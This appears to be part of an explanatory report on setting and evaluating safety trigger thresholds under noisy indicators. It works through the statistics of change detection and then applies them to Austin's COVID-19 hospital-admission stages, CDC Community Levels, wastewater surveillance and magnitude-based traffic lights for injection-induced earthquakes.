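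Because the delay depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 4.6 readings to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation, and 1.2 for a shift of two. Noise affects the delay much more. Halving the noise doubles $\delta$, quadruples $I$ and cuts the delay to about a quarter. Averaging every four readings before applying CUSUM doesn't give this benefit, since each average carries four times the information but takes four times as long to collect.

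Small shifts can take a long time to detect. Veeravalli and Banerjee show a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th reading. The change is invisible to the eye, and a related detection method needs about 500 more readings to find it, or nearly ten years if readings are weekly.

Most of this literature fixes the rate of false alarms and then minimises the delay. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, instead fixes the delay and minimises the false alarms. That suits a safety rule better, because the margin determines how long officials can wait. Each extra reading they can wait for multiplies the time between false alarms by about $e^I$, which is 1.6 for a shift of one standard deviation and 7.4 for a shift of two. A wider margin therefore lets officials reduce false alarms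 as well as leaving room for overshoot.

In its basic form, the theory assumes independent readings and a sudden shift of known size that then stays constant. This fits a growing hazard imperfectly, because the hazard moves further from its old level every day, so later readings carry more evidence than early ones. Designers who don't know the size of the shift can use a version that tests all plausible sizes at once. Lorden showed that this version is about as fast as the basic one when false alarms are rare, but it generally requires storing all past readings instead of a single running total.

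### What should a false alarm cost?

Statistics can give the delay for each rate of false alarms, but choosing between them requires putting a cost on each kind of error. In the simplest case, officials must decide once, on the evidence they have. Let $p$ be the probability that the hazard has crossed the threshold, $M$ the cost of missing a real crossing and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Acting is the better choice when $pM$ exceeds $(1-p)F$, which means when

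$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a missed crossing does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should act once the probability that the hazard has crossed the threshold reaches 10%. If the noise is normally distributed and officials have no other information about where the hazard lies, this happens when the reading is 1.28 standard deviations below the threshold. For a threshold of 20 admissions a day, with a standard deviation of 2 in the average, the rule should fire at about 17.4. Designers who set the threshold by simulating noisy readings have already made this adjustment and should not make it again.

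Officials can usually wait for another reading, and the Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved that version of the problem in the 1960s. He assumed that if the change has not come yet, it is equally likely to come at each reading. The best policy under that assumption, according to Karunamuni and Zhang's *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, is to stop waiting as soon as the probability that the change has happened passes a fixed level. That level depends on how many readings of delay officials would accept to avoid one false alarm.

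Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated this policy for a shift of one standard deviation with a 1% chance of change at each reading. When they allowed a 12% chance of a false alarm, the average delay was 6.9 readings. Lowering that chance to 0.56% doubled the delay to 13.9 readings, and lowering it a further thousandfold doubled the delay again, to 27.6. The standard version treats every reading of delay as equally harmful, which suits a hazard that grows by a fixed amount each day. If the hazard grows exponentially, each day of waiting does more harm than the last, so the rule should fire sooner.

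In Austin, each stage had to last at least two weeks, so one misleading average could have closed indoor dining for that long. A false alarm may also make people take the next one less seriously. If they comply less, the measures slow the hazard less, and a margin calculated for full compliance becomes too small. $F$ should include this harm, although it is harder to estimate than lost restaurant sales.

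Even a fairly accurate rule can raise mostly false alarms if real crossings are rare. Suppose one review in 100 follows a real crossing, and the rule catches 90% of those but also fires at 5% of the other reviews. Fewer than one alarm in six is then real. Residents who conclude that most alarms are false would be right, but the rule might still be worth having if missing a crossing is harmful enough.

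### Readings just under the line

Seismologists generally accept an uncertainty of ±0.2 in an earthquake's magnitude. Kao and Babaie Mahani (2015), in *Traffic Light Protocol for Induced Seismicity*, warn that this can become a serious problem when a rule for fluid injection depends mainly on magnitude. Suppose a driller has to stop at magnitude 4.0 and the network measures 3.9. If 0.2 is one standard deviation and the seismologists have no other information, there is a 31% chance that the true magnitude was above 4.0. If 0.2 is two standard deviations, the chance is 16%.

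Whether the driller should stop depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the operator must show that the hazard is below the threshold, the driller can continue only if the whole error band lies under 4.0, and so must stop at any reading of 3.8 or more. If the regulator must show that the hazard is above the threshold, the driller can continue until a reading passes 4.2. An earthquake reported at 3.9 would therefore stop the pumps only under the first rule.

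Each burden of proof implies a judgment about how bad a missed crossing is compared with a false alarm. With a band of one standard deviation either way, acting unless shown safe means acting once the chance of a real crossing reaches 16%, which makes sense if a missed crossing is about five times as bad as a false alarm. Acting only when shown dangerous makes sense if the reverse is true. With a band of two standard deviations, the ratio is 43 to one, so the width of the band matters as much as the choice of burden.

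The burden of proof also changes the operator's incentives. Operators who must show that they are safe have a reason to pay for better instruments, because these let them work closer to the threshold. If regulators must show danger instead, a noisier measurement lets the operator carry on for longer.

The main objection to acting unless safety is shown is that some indicators are too noisy to show it. If the error were 1.0 instead of 0.2, the driller would have to stop at magnitude 3.0, and a site that often had earthquakes of that size would hardly operate. Anthropic faced a version of this choice in 2026, when an estimate of its research speed came close to a threshold it had set for itself. As a compromise, a staged rule can start a less disruptive, reversible stage when the error band first touches the threshold, and a more disruptive stage only when the reading itself crosses it.

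## How did hospital-based triggers perform against COVID-19?

Austin's thresholds of 10, 20 and 120 hospital admissions a day came from a computer search. Yang and colleagues simulated the city's epidemic 300 times, from October 2020 to September 2021, with chance variation in how the virus spread. They looked for thresholds that kept COVID-19 patients within the 331 intensive-care beds in at least 95% of the runs. Among those, they chose the set with the lowest expected cost of restrictions:

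$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\Big(\max_t U_t \le 331\Big) \ge 0.95.$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of thresholds, $s_t$ the stage on day $t$, $c(s_t)$ the cost of a day in that stage, and $U_t$ the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care. The two-week minimum stay in each stage applied in the simulations too.

| Stage | Average daily admissions | Reproduction number if nobody is immune | Cost per day |
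|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Below 10 | 2.29 | 1 |
| Yellow | 10 to 20 | 1.87 | 10 |
| Orange | 20 to 120 | 1.45 | 100 |
| Red | Above 120 | 1.02 | 1,000 |

The tenfold increase in cost from each stage to the next is an assumption. It leads the search to accept up to ten days without indoor dining to avoid one day of sheltering in place.

The reproduction numbers come from Austin's hospital data for February to October 2020. Even in the red stage, the number stays slightly above one. In the simplest models, this number is proportional to the share of people who can still catch the disease. Infections would then start to decline in the red stage once about 2% of people were immune. The orange stage would slow the epidemic, but infections would not start to decline until about 31% were immune.

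The designers based the limit on intensive-care beds because those would run out first. By August 2020, about 30% of Austin's COVID-19 inpatients were in intensive care. At that rate, the 331 intensive-care beds would fill when about 1,100 patients were in hospital, well below the 1,500 the hospitals could take.

### Five rules in one simulated city

Yang and colleagues then ran their rule and four alternatives through 300 new simulations. They had also optimised two of the alternatives for Austin: a rule with only yellow and red stages, and a four-stage rule that protected total hospital beds instead of intensive care. The third used thresholds from France's alert system, which tracked the share of intensive-care beds occupied by COVID-19 patients, and the fourth used the Harvard Global Health Institute's thresholds for new cases.

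| Rule | Red stage begins above | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity | Median days in red | Median peak in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | 120 admissions a day | 2.7% | 14 | 255 |
| Optimised, two stages | 90 admissions a day | 1.7% | 65 | 268 |
| Optimised for total hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 20% | 0 | 275 |
| French | 60% of intensive-care beds | 38% | 39 | 312 |
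| Harvard | 25 new cases per 100,000 people a day | 0% | 42 | 122 |

The University of Texas at Austin's press release, *System Linked to Operational Hospitals, Shorter Lockdowns, Lives Saved*, reports that Austin's rule prevented surges better than the French rule and avoided lockdowns better than the Harvard rule. That is correct as a comparison of complete rules in the simulation, but it doesn't show that admissions are a better indicator than bed occupancy or cases, because nobody had fitted the French and Harvard thresholds to Austin.

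The rule for total hospital beds uses the same indicator as the four-stage rule and the same lower thresholds of 10 and 20, but starts the red stage at 200 admissions instead of 120. That change alone raises the chance of running out of intensive-care beds from 2.7% to 20%. In at least 95% of runs with the higher threshold, the city never entered the red stage, so most of the shortages happened during the orange stage.

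The French threshold left too small a margin for Austin. Under it, the red stage started at 199 intensive-care patients, and the number peaked at 312 in the median run. In the worst 5% of runs, it reached at least 426, more than twice the threshold. If that factor held at lower thresholds, starting the red stage at about 155 patients, or 47% of capacity, would have kept the number within capacity in 95% of runs. The city would then have spent more days under restrictions, but the table lacks the data to estimate how many more.

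The Harvard rule, by contrast, was too strict. Its median peak of 122 patients filled only 37% of the beds, so Austin could have raised the thresholds and spent less time in the red stage. The rule also benefited from the simulation's assumption that testing always caught one infection in ten. In reality that share kept changing, which is why the designers had rejected case counts.

Castillo-Laborde and colleagues used a model of Santiago, Chile, to compare indicators for triggering lockdowns over five years. They adjusted each indicator's threshold until intensive care peaked at 1,200 patients, so that they could compare time in lockdown at the same peak. A rule based on average intensive-care occupancy required lockdowns on 36% of days, compared with 31% for average active cases, 29% for the change in intensive-care occupancy, and 26% for the change in active cases. In the model, the average-occupancy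 rule therefore required three to six more months of lockdown than the rules based on active cases. To hold the peak at 1,200, it had to start a lockdown at an average of 253 patients, or 21% of the limit, far below the 60% in the French system.

But the ranking depends on the epidemic. In the same researchers' model of China, the rule based on average detected infections required lockdowns on 31% of days, and the rule based on average hospital patients required them on 57%. The two rules based on changes were the worst, at 71% and 74%. The models also contain no noise. In Santiago, the rule based on changes in intensive care would lock down seven million people whenever occupancy rose by more than about six patients in two weeks, which could easily happen by chance.

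Counting only red days also makes the four-stage rule look better than it is, because it leaves out orange days, when indoor dining is closed. On 1 January 2021, 15% of the simulated cities were in red and the rest were in orange. The four-stage rule had 51 fewer red days than the two-stage rule at the median. The designers' weights count those as equivalent to 510 orange days, but a restaurant owner might weigh the two stages differently.

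### What if people don't comply?

All five results assume that people respond to each stage as they did in 2020. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may fail to protect the hospitals if people are less careful, and that it will keep restrictions in place longer than necessary if they are more careful.

*Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, shows how much behaviour can matter. It presents a rule for Austin with two settings, lockdown and relaxation. A lockdown would start when the seven-day average passed 80 admissions a day, or 215 after September 2020. The later threshold could be higher because many people would by then be immune, so the epidemic could grow less. The lockdown would end once admissions had fallen below the threshold and COVID-19 patients filled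 less than 60% of the available beds.

Under this rule, the simulated city spent an average of 135 days in lockdown up to September 2021, including the 38 days it had already spent in lockdown. A threshold chosen by guesswork could make lockdowns much longer than necessary. For example, starting them at 50 admissions would also have protected the hospitals, but with over 150 more days of lockdown.

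These results assumed that shielding cut transmission to high-risk people by 95%. If it cut transmission by only 80%, the original thresholds no longer worked. The best replacements were 30 admissions a day until the end of July 2020 and 110 after that. Even with these, the city needed 346 days of lockdown, and deaths rose from about 2,900 to 6,500. Less caution during the relaxed periods affected the thresholds' performance much less than weaker shielding did. The study left out the delay between an order and the public's response, so it probably set the thresholds too high.

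The death figures also show that a rule can keep an indicator within its limit and still permit a great deal of harm that the limit does not cover. Projected deaths were 2,957 with no further lockdowns, hardly more than the 2,929 under the optimised rule. The first figure excludes extra deaths among the 23,000 patients who would have gone without critical care, and the whole purpose of the rule was to prevent those deaths. Continuous lockdown would have held deaths to 81 but would have lasted 555 days. Duque and colleagues state that they did not design the rule to minimise illness and death.

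### The winter of 2020–21

Estimates of Austin's hospital capacity for COVID-19 patients fell twice in 2020. The two-stage study had assumed about 3,240 hospital beds, but by June the hospitals put the number at 1,500. In October they cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity for COVID-19 from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang and colleagues reran the search and found that the orange and red stages should start at lower thresholds.

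City leaders feared that announcing the lower thresholds immediately would undermine public trust, so they waited until admissions began to rise. This left time to prepare residents before the city reached the new thresholds. Until the announcement, the published thresholds were higher than the designers thought safe.

Austin entered the red stage on 23 December. The number of patients in intensive care kept rising for another 20 days and peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021. Some of that rise was unavoidable because admissions lag infections by ten days and intensive-care numbers peak later than admissions. The city returned to orange on 9 February after 48 days in red, more than three times the median in the simulations, although those had assumed 331 beds. It moved to yellow on 13 March.

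The rule did what its designers had promised, though "just barely", in their words. It probably would have failed with the original thresholds, because they would have delayed the red stage and the margin left no room for delay. One winter is also weak evidence for a 95% guarantee, since a rule with a 30% chance of failing each winter would still succeed in seven winters out of ten.

By 22 March 2021, Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people. The figure was 120 in Houston's county, 143 in Dallas's, 162 in San Antonio's and 161 in Texas as a whole. The university's press release lists Austin's death rate, the lowest of any large Texas city, among the system's successes. These rates are not adjusted for differences between the cities in age, income and the number of people who can work from home. Yang and colleagues add that the Austin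 area spent fewer days under state-ordered restrictions that winter than any of the other 21 hospital regions in Texas. That figure covers only the state's orders, not the burden of the city's own stages.

The designers checked their assumptions every week, and up to May 2021 only the loss of intensive-care beds led them to revise the thresholds. In later waves the city followed the admissions number less strictly, and officials weighed it alongside other indicators when they relaxed measures after Delta. Duque and colleagues had recommended some flexibility from the beginning, arguing that city leaders could reasonably delay a lockdown if an outbreak in one nursing home pushed admissions over the threshold.

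### The same number, a different danger

In February 2022 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) introduced COVID-19 Community Levels, a national system that rated every county low, medium or high. A county with fewer than 200 new cases per 100,000 people in a week was rated high if it had at least 20 new hospital admissions per 100,000, or if COVID-19 patients filled at least 15% of its inpatient beds. For counties with 200 or more cases per 100,000, the thresholds were 10 admissions per 100,000 or 10% of beds. CDC (2022) updated the ratings every Thursday and recommended masks in indoor public places in counties rated high.

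CDC chose these indicators because they had correlated with deaths and intensive-care use three weeks later. By the time the system started, the Omicron variant had changed that relationship. Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023), in *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, tested how well the levels and several alternatives predicted whether a state or county would exceed one COVID-19 death per 100,000 people per week three weeks later. In the third quarter of 2022, cases, admissions and bed occupancy rose, but deaths stayed lower than in earlier waves. Thresholds fitted to 2021 therefore caused false alarms in 2022, even with perfectly accurate data.

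To remedy this, they refitted the thresholds every week, using recent data to estimate the probability of high mortality from the current indicators. They rated a place high risk if that probability exceeded $F/(F+M)$, the cut-off that balances false alarms ($F$) against missed warnings ($M$). These moving thresholds predicted deaths and intensive-care use better than fixed ones for both states and counties.

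Refitting has its own lag because the method compares admissions with deaths three weeks later. With the shortest training period, this week's threshold reflects admissions from three to six weeks ago, and a new variant can spread widely in that time. Weekly changes also make a threshold much less useful to the public, since a restaurant owner can't plan around a number that keeps changing. Bilinski and colleagues argue that officials should explain the updating method openly, to avoid suspicion that they are changing the threshold unfairly.

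Yaesoubi, You and colleagues (2023), in *Generating simple classification rules to predict local surges in COVID-19 hospitalizations*, also point out that CDC did not derive its Community Levels thresholds from the chance that local hospitals would run out of capacity. Austin's designers had started from that chance. Under CDC's thresholds, a county rated medium might have been closer to running out of beds than one rated high.

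### How much earlier can a trigger fire?

Infections show up in other data before they show up in hospitals. Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues (2023), in *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators*, measured the differences in timing across the United States from April 2022 to March 2023 by shifting each data series backwards or forwards until it matched hospital admissions as closely as possible.

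| Indicator | Timing relative to hospital admissions |
|---|---|
| Share of tests positive | 4 days earlier |
| Share of emergency visits for COVID-19 | 4 days earlier |
| Reported cases | 1 day earlier |
| Share of intensive-care beds occupied | 4 days later |
| Deaths, by date of death | 8 days later |
| Deaths, as added up from local reports | 21 days later |

Case counts gave little warning. People usually test positive well before they are ill enough for hospital, but slow reporting can use up that lead, and the study couldn't separate the two effects. In the two rows for deaths, reporting alone made a difference of 13 days, with the same deaths appearing sooner in death certificates than in the totals from local agencies. Scobie and colleagues treat all these lags as minimums because they worked with completed data, while officials had to use incomplete figures for the most recent days.

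By the overshoot formula, acting four days sooner on a hazard that doubles every ten days lowers its peak by 24%. Acting one day sooner lowers it by 7%, which would hardly make up for the less reliable data.

Wastewater could give earlier warning, because infected people shed the virus into the sewers whether or not they take a test or see a doctor. A review, *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine*, describes a study in Attica, Greece, in which virus levels in sewage led hospital admissions by eight days. In Ottawa and Hamilton, Canada, the lead shrank after mass vaccination from 10–14 days to three or four.

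Laboratories then need time to process the samples. *Using Wastewater Surveillance Data to Support the COVID-19 Response*, a CDC report, says results must be available within five to seven days of sampling to be useful for decisions. A delay of that length cuts an eight-day lead to between one and three days and eliminates a four-day lead. Hospital reports are also delayed, but usually by less.

Wastewater readings, like the Community Levels, had a changing relationship with the outcomes they were used to predict. *Use of Wastewater Metrics to Track COVID-19 in the US* (Varkila, Montez-Rath and colleagues, 2023) followed 268 counties from January to September 2022. Its main measure ranked each week's virus concentration against past readings from the same treatment plant. The study tested whether this ranking could identify weeks that came two weeks before high admissions, defined as at least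 10 per 100,000 people. In the first quarter, a randomly chosen week that preceded high admissions had a higher ranking than a randomly chosen week that did not 86% of the time. The best single threshold caught 80% of the weeks that preceded high admissions and gave a false alarm in 22% of the others.

The measure became less accurate over the next two quarters, as immunity spread and fewer infections led to hospital admission. Current admissions also became worse at predicting future admissions over those months, so the problem was not limited to sewage. Varkila and colleagues also tested the 15-day percentage change in virus concentration, which predicted barely better than chance. The readings fluctuated too much for rates of change to work as well as they had in the noise-free model of Santiago.

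### Do more indicators help?

Many governments dealt with unreliable indicators by using several at once. New York's reopening plan, for example, tracked seven. Castillo-Laborde and colleagues asked in 2020 whether extra indicators would produce better policies, and left the question open.

Case counts made little difference to CDC's Community Levels, although CDC had included them to give early warning of a surge. Scobie and colleagues found that the levels agreed with a simpler rating based on admissions alone more than 99% of the time across 3,220 counties, partly because both used thresholds of 10 and 20 admissions. CDC switched to admissions alone in May 2023, when it lost the authority to collect some of the other data. Bilinski and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they compared predictions with later outcomes. When they updated the thresholds regularly, admissions alone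 predicted deaths and intensive-care use as well as admissions, cases and bed occupancy together.

Adding an indicator helps only if it contains information that the others lack. Cases, admissions and occupied beds all follow from the same infections, so they mostly repeat one another, and each has its own errors. Varkila and colleagues found that combining their two wastewater measures worked no better than using the good one alone.

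Yaesoubi and colleagues trained simple decision rules on 2,000 simulated local epidemics to predict whether COVID-19 patients would exceed a hospital capacity of 15 per 100,000 people within eight weeks. The first rule could use hospital occupancy, new admissions and vaccination coverage, but the training procedure dropped vaccination because it didn't improve the predictions. On 500 new simulations, this rule was right 86.6% of the time and missed 6% of the surges that exceeded capacity. A second rule could also use the share of infections caused by a new variant. It was right 87.0% of the time and raised fewer false alarms, but it missed 15% of the surges.

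A health officer who wanted fewer false alarms could have raised the threshold on the hospital data instead of paying for genetic sequencing. The variant data improved the predictions slightly while few beds were occupied. Once more patients arrived, the hospital numbers already reflected how fast the variant spread and how ill it made people.

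## How did magnitude-based traffic lights perform against earthquakes caused by injection?

A driller can learn an earthquake's magnitude within minutes, whereas hospital admissions lag infections by about ten days. Even so, the hazard has risen far above the threshold at injection sites that used traffic lights. Stress on a fault becomes apparent only when the fault slips, and by then the injected water is already underground.

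### Why pumping causes earthquakes

Companies inject fluid to crack gas-bearing shale (hydraulic fracturing), to open up hot rock for geothermal power and to dispose of waste water. Friction holds a fault in place while the surrounding rock presses its two faces together. Water in the fault pushes them apart, and the fault slips when

$$\tau > \mu(\sigma_n - p).$$

Here $\tau$ is the stress along the fault, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction, $\sigma_n$ the stress pressing its faces together and $p$ the water pressure. With $\mu = 0.6$, $\sigma_n = 50$ megapascals and $p = 20$, friction can resist 18 megapascals. If pumping raises $p$ to 25, friction can resist only 15, and a fault with $\tau = 16$ will slip.

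Few wells meet a fault that close to slipping. In *Real-Time Imaging, Forecasting, and Management of Human-Induced Seismicity at Preston New Road*, Clarke, Verdon and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.3% of wells in British Columbia and Alberta are linked to earthquakes above magnitude 3, even though hydraulic fracturing causes unusually many earthquakes there.

When the pumps stop, pressure near the well falls, but the water further out keeps spreading and can reach another fault days later. Earlier slips may also shift stress onto neighbouring faults. Seismologists call the earthquakes that follow the end of injection *trailing events*. They are an example of a hazard that keeps growing after the safety response.

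### Berlín and Basel

A geothermal project at Berlín, El Salvador, used the first traffic light. *Control of Hazard Due to Seismicity Induced by a Hot Fractured Rock* (Bommer et al.) explains that the engineers expected only small earthquakes, if any, but that many nearby buildings were highly vulnerable. The engineers worked out how much ground shaking adobe houses could withstand, and then what magnitude of earthquake at the depth of injection would produce it. The operator pumped as planned under a green light, proceeded with caution under amber, and stopped pumping under red.

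A magnitude 4.4 earthquake struck after the pumps had stopped. The shaking exceeded the red threshold, but nobody reported damage, because a brief jolt can reach a high peak speed without carrying enough energy to harm a building. Shaking is more directly related to damage than magnitude is, but the reading depends on where the instruments are, and passing traffic can trigger them. Most later schemes therefore use magnitude, which seismologists can calculate quickly even if one instrument fails.

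A geothermal project in Basel, Switzerland, adapted the scheme for its well in 2006, with four levels instead of three and a magnitude threshold of 2.9. From 2 December the operator pumped about 11,500 cubic metres of water into rock five kilometres down. *Validating induced seismicity forecast models* (Király-Proag, Zechar and colleagues, 2016) reports that the operator had planned to pump for 21 days but stopped after six because of intense seismicity. A magnitude 3.4 earthquake followed the halt, and three more of about magnitude 3 came by February 2007. Residents claimed about 6 million Swiss francs, mostly for small cracks in plaster, and a later risk study led to the project's end.

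The early earthquakes at Basel suggested that larger ones were likely, but the traffic light could not use this information. It compared each earthquake with a fixed threshold and did not account for how fast the small ones were accumulating.

### How far do magnitudes jump?

A traffic light works only if magnitudes rise gradually enough to trigger amber and red before a damaging earthquake, and if they stop rising soon after pumping stops. Baisch, Koch and Muntendam-Bos (2019), in *Traffic light systems*, checked both assumptions against a dozen geothermal injections and 26 Dutch gas fields. Magnitudes at the injection sites generally started low and rose gradually, but the largest earthquake often came after pumping ended. At some of the gas fields, where companies extract gas instead of injecting fluid, the first earthquakes were of magnitude 2.7 or more and came without detectable warning.

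The most complete evidence on hydraulic fracturing comes from 35 earthquake sequences in Canada, China, Britain and the United States. A *magnitude jump* is the difference between an earthquake's magnitude and the largest earlier magnitude in its sequence, when the new earthquake is larger.

| Increase in magnitude | Largest jump in the sequence | Growth after injection ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% |
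| Under 1 unit | 60% | 17% |
| 1 to 2 units | 23% | 9% |
| Over 2 units | 11% | 0% |
| No earlier earthquake detected | 6% | – |

The largest confirmed jump was 2.7 magnitude units. Earthquakes after injection stopped added at most 1.6 units, though in one case the largest came 23 days later. No sequence combined a large jump during injection with large growth afterwards. In 17 of the 24 sequences with full records, the largest earthquake came in the later part, so magnitudes tend to build up.

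The typical well is safer than the table suggests, because researchers rarely publish papers about wells that cause no trouble. Some of the jumps in magnitude may also reflect poor detection. At Septimus in British Columbia, the first analysis found no warning earthquakes, but later analyses of the recordings found some. A regulator setting a margin still has to plan for the wells that do cause trouble.

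Earthquake statistics give a rough check on the trailing events. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, the number of earthquakes above magnitude $m$ is proportional to $10^{-bm}$. The constant $b$ is usually near 1, which makes earthquakes ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. Suppose $n_1$ earthquakes occur during injection and $n_2$ after it, all drawn from this distribution. The chance that the largest trailing event exceeds everything before it by at least $\Delta$ units is

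$$P = \frac{n_2\,10^{-b\Delta}}{n_1 + n_2\,10^{-b\Delta}}.$$

If there are 20 trailing events for every 100 earlier ones, the chance that a trailing event exceeds the largest earlier one is 17%, and the chance that it does so by a full magnitude unit is 2%. In the 35 sequences, the observed rates were 26% and 9%. The higher rates could reflect the selection of bad cases or a larger share of trailing events than the calculation assumes.

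In 85% of the sequences, neither a jump nor a trailing event added more than two units of magnitude. The red light may therefore need to be set two units, or even two and a half, below the magnitude the regulator wants to avoid. Seismic moment measures the size of an earthquake from the area that slips, the distance it slips and the stiffness of the rock. It grows by a factor of $10^{1.5}$, or about 32, for each unit of magnitude, so two units are a factor of 1,000. With a two-unit margin, an operator trying to avoid a magnitude 4 earthquake would have to stop injecting after a magnitude 2 earthquake, which has a thousandth of the moment.

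Waste-water disposal and gas storage, where companies pump large volumes slowly for years, show similar jumps in magnitude. The largest jump was under one magnitude unit in 75% of sequences and over two units in one sequence. Trailing events, the earthquakes that follow the end of pumping, raised the maximum magnitude in 11% of sequences, but few of these operators stopped pumping in response to an earthquake, so there were fewer chances to observe such events. At some sites the first detected earthquake came as much as 15 years after injection began, and a traffic light would have stayed green until then.

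### Red lights from 0.5 to 4.0

Regulators have chosen very different thresholds. For hydraulic fracturing, the red light was magnitude 0.5 in Britain, 1.0 in Ohio, 2.7 in California, 3.5 in Oklahoma, and 4.0 in Illinois and around Fox Creek, Alberta. As Clarke and colleagues point out, an earthquake at the Fox Creek threshold has over 175,000 times the seismic moment of one at the British threshold.

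With a margin of two magnitude units, the Canadian red light at 4.0 would suit a regulator who wanted to avoid a magnitude 6 earthquake. It leaves almost no margin against damage to light wooden houses, some of which can start at about magnitude 4. Hydraulic fracturing in western Canada has caused earthquakes of up to magnitude 4.6. The absence of larger ones can't be credited entirely to the traffic lights, because some of the earthquakes above 4 happened before the rules were introduced, and the local geology may not produce larger ones.

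The case for a high threshold at Fox Creek is that few people live nearby. Alberta set lower red lights near the town of Red Deer (magnitude 3.0) and the Brazeau Dam (magnitude 2.5). *Red-light thresholds for induced seismicity in the UK* (Schultz, Baptie and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many people would be disturbed if an operator stopped at each threshold. It found that the British public would accept about as much disturbance as Alberta's thresholds already allowed. Because Lancashire is more crowded than rural Alberta, a weaker earthquake there can disturb as many people.

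### What the British threshold cost

Britain introduced its red light after a magnitude 2.3 earthquake at the Preese Hall well in Lancashire in 2011. After any earthquake above magnitude 0.5, the operator had to stop pumping, reduce the pressure, check the well and wait 18 hours. The regulator aimed to keep felt earthquakes to a minimum and prevent damaging ones. Clarke and colleagues put the start of cosmetic damage at about magnitude 3.5, three units above the threshold.

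The energy company Cuadrilla first pumped under this rule in late 2018, at Preston New Road, a few kilometres from Preese Hall. Eight earthquakes exceeded magnitude 0.5, and the largest reached 1.5. Five of the eight came after the relevant pumping had ended, so there was no injection left to halt. Cuadrilla had planned to fracture 41 sections of the well but managed only 17. Only two of these received the planned 50 tons of sand, which holds the cracks open so that gas can flow. Most of the sand goes in towards the end, so a halt midway wastes the whole section.

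The traffic light performed worse at the second well, where a magnitude 1.6 earthquake triggered the red light on 21 August 2019. Cuadrilla resumed injection on 23 August. A magnitude 2.1 earthquake followed the next day, and a magnitude 2.9 earthquake on 26 August, more than 72 hours after the last injection. The largest earthquake was 2.4 magnitude units above the red-light threshold, which means its seismic moment was about 4,000 times that of an earthquake at the threshold. Residents reported fine cracks in 97 homes and wider ones in 50. Nobody had verified these reports, and Schultz and colleagues' model predicts about 61 homes with fine cracks and almost none with wider ones. Cuadrilla had fractured seven of 47 planned sections. In November the government imposed a moratorium on hydraulic fracturing, which was still in force in October 2023.

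Britain's threshold, the strictest in use, kept magnitudes below 3.5, but residents still felt a frightening earthquake and the company still lost its business. One reason is that the response required at a red light was lenient. The operator could resume the next day, so Schultz and colleagues argue that the British red light was really an amber one.

A pause does little if the pressure and stress on the fault remain. At Pohang in South Korea, a geothermal project had a red light at magnitude 2.0, which a magnitude 3.2 earthquake exceeded in April 2017. The operator injected again in August and September, and a magnitude 5.5 earthquake followed. In both places, magnitudes continued from their earlier level instead of starting low again. A red-light rule that lets pumping resume on the same fault should require some evidence that the stress has gone down, which 18 quiet hours don't provide.

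### Thresholds that follow a forecast

Traffic lights remain the usual tool despite this record. Clean Air Task Force's *Induced Seismicity Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends legally requiring all next-generation geothermal projects to have protocols for managing these earthquakes. Researchers have also tried to replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts to the rock's behavior. Bachmann, Wiemer and colleagues (2011) proposed an early version based on probabilities and tested it on past data.

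Mignan, Broccardo and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous decision-making against induced seismicity in deep fluid injections*, derive such a threshold from a simple model. During injection, earthquakes come at a rate proportional to the flow $\dot V$. Afterwards the rate decays exponentially, with a typical time $t_d$. The expected number of earthquakes of magnitude $m$ or more over the whole project is then

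$$N(m) = 10^{a - bm}\,(V + t_d \dot V),$$

where $V$ is the total volume injected, $\dot V$ the flow when pumping stops, and $a$ a measure of how readily the rock responds. The authorities choose a dangerous magnitude $m_{\text{saf}}$ and a small probability $Y$ of reaching it that they will accept. The operator stops at the first earthquake of magnitude $m_{\text{th}}$, which the model expects when $10^{a - b m_{\text{th}}}V = 1$. Setting $N(m_{\text{saf}})$ equal to $Y$ and substituting gives

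$$m_{\text{th}} = m_{\text{saf}} + \frac{1}{b}\log_{10}\!\left(Y - 10^{a - b m_{\text{saf}}}\, t_d \dot V\right).$$

If trailing events are negligible, the margin is $\log_{10}(1/Y)/b$, where $Y$ is the accepted chance of the earthquake that the rule is meant to prevent. With $b = 1$, a regulator who accepts a 1% chance needs a margin of two magnitude units, and one who accepts only a 0.1% chance needs three.

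The second term in the bracket is the expected number of dangerous earthquakes after the pumps stop. If this term alone exceeds $Y$, the logarithm is undefined and no red light can meet the standard, so the operator would have to reduce the flow before stopping. Apart from this, slower pumping hardly lowers the risk in this model, because the risk depends mainly on total volume. An amber light that only slows the pumps would delay a dangerous earthquake without making it much less likely.

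The threshold is very sensitive to $b$. In their example for Basel, Mignan and colleagues accept a probability of one in 100,000 for an earthquake of magnitude 5.8, to keep an individual's risk of death below one in a million. If trailing events are left out, the red light would be at a magnitude of about −0.45 if $b$ is 0.8, 0.8 if $b$ is 1, and 2.7 if $b$ is 1.6. Past injections have produced values of $b$ across this range. The operator has to estimate $b$ from small earthquakes as they occur, and at Basel it changed sharply during the injection.

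The model described three of eight past injections well, four fairly well and one poorly. In simulations of Basel, the adaptive red light met the safety standard on average, but the same model had generated the simulated earthquakes. The simulations therefore test whether the calculations are correct more than whether the method would work in real rock.

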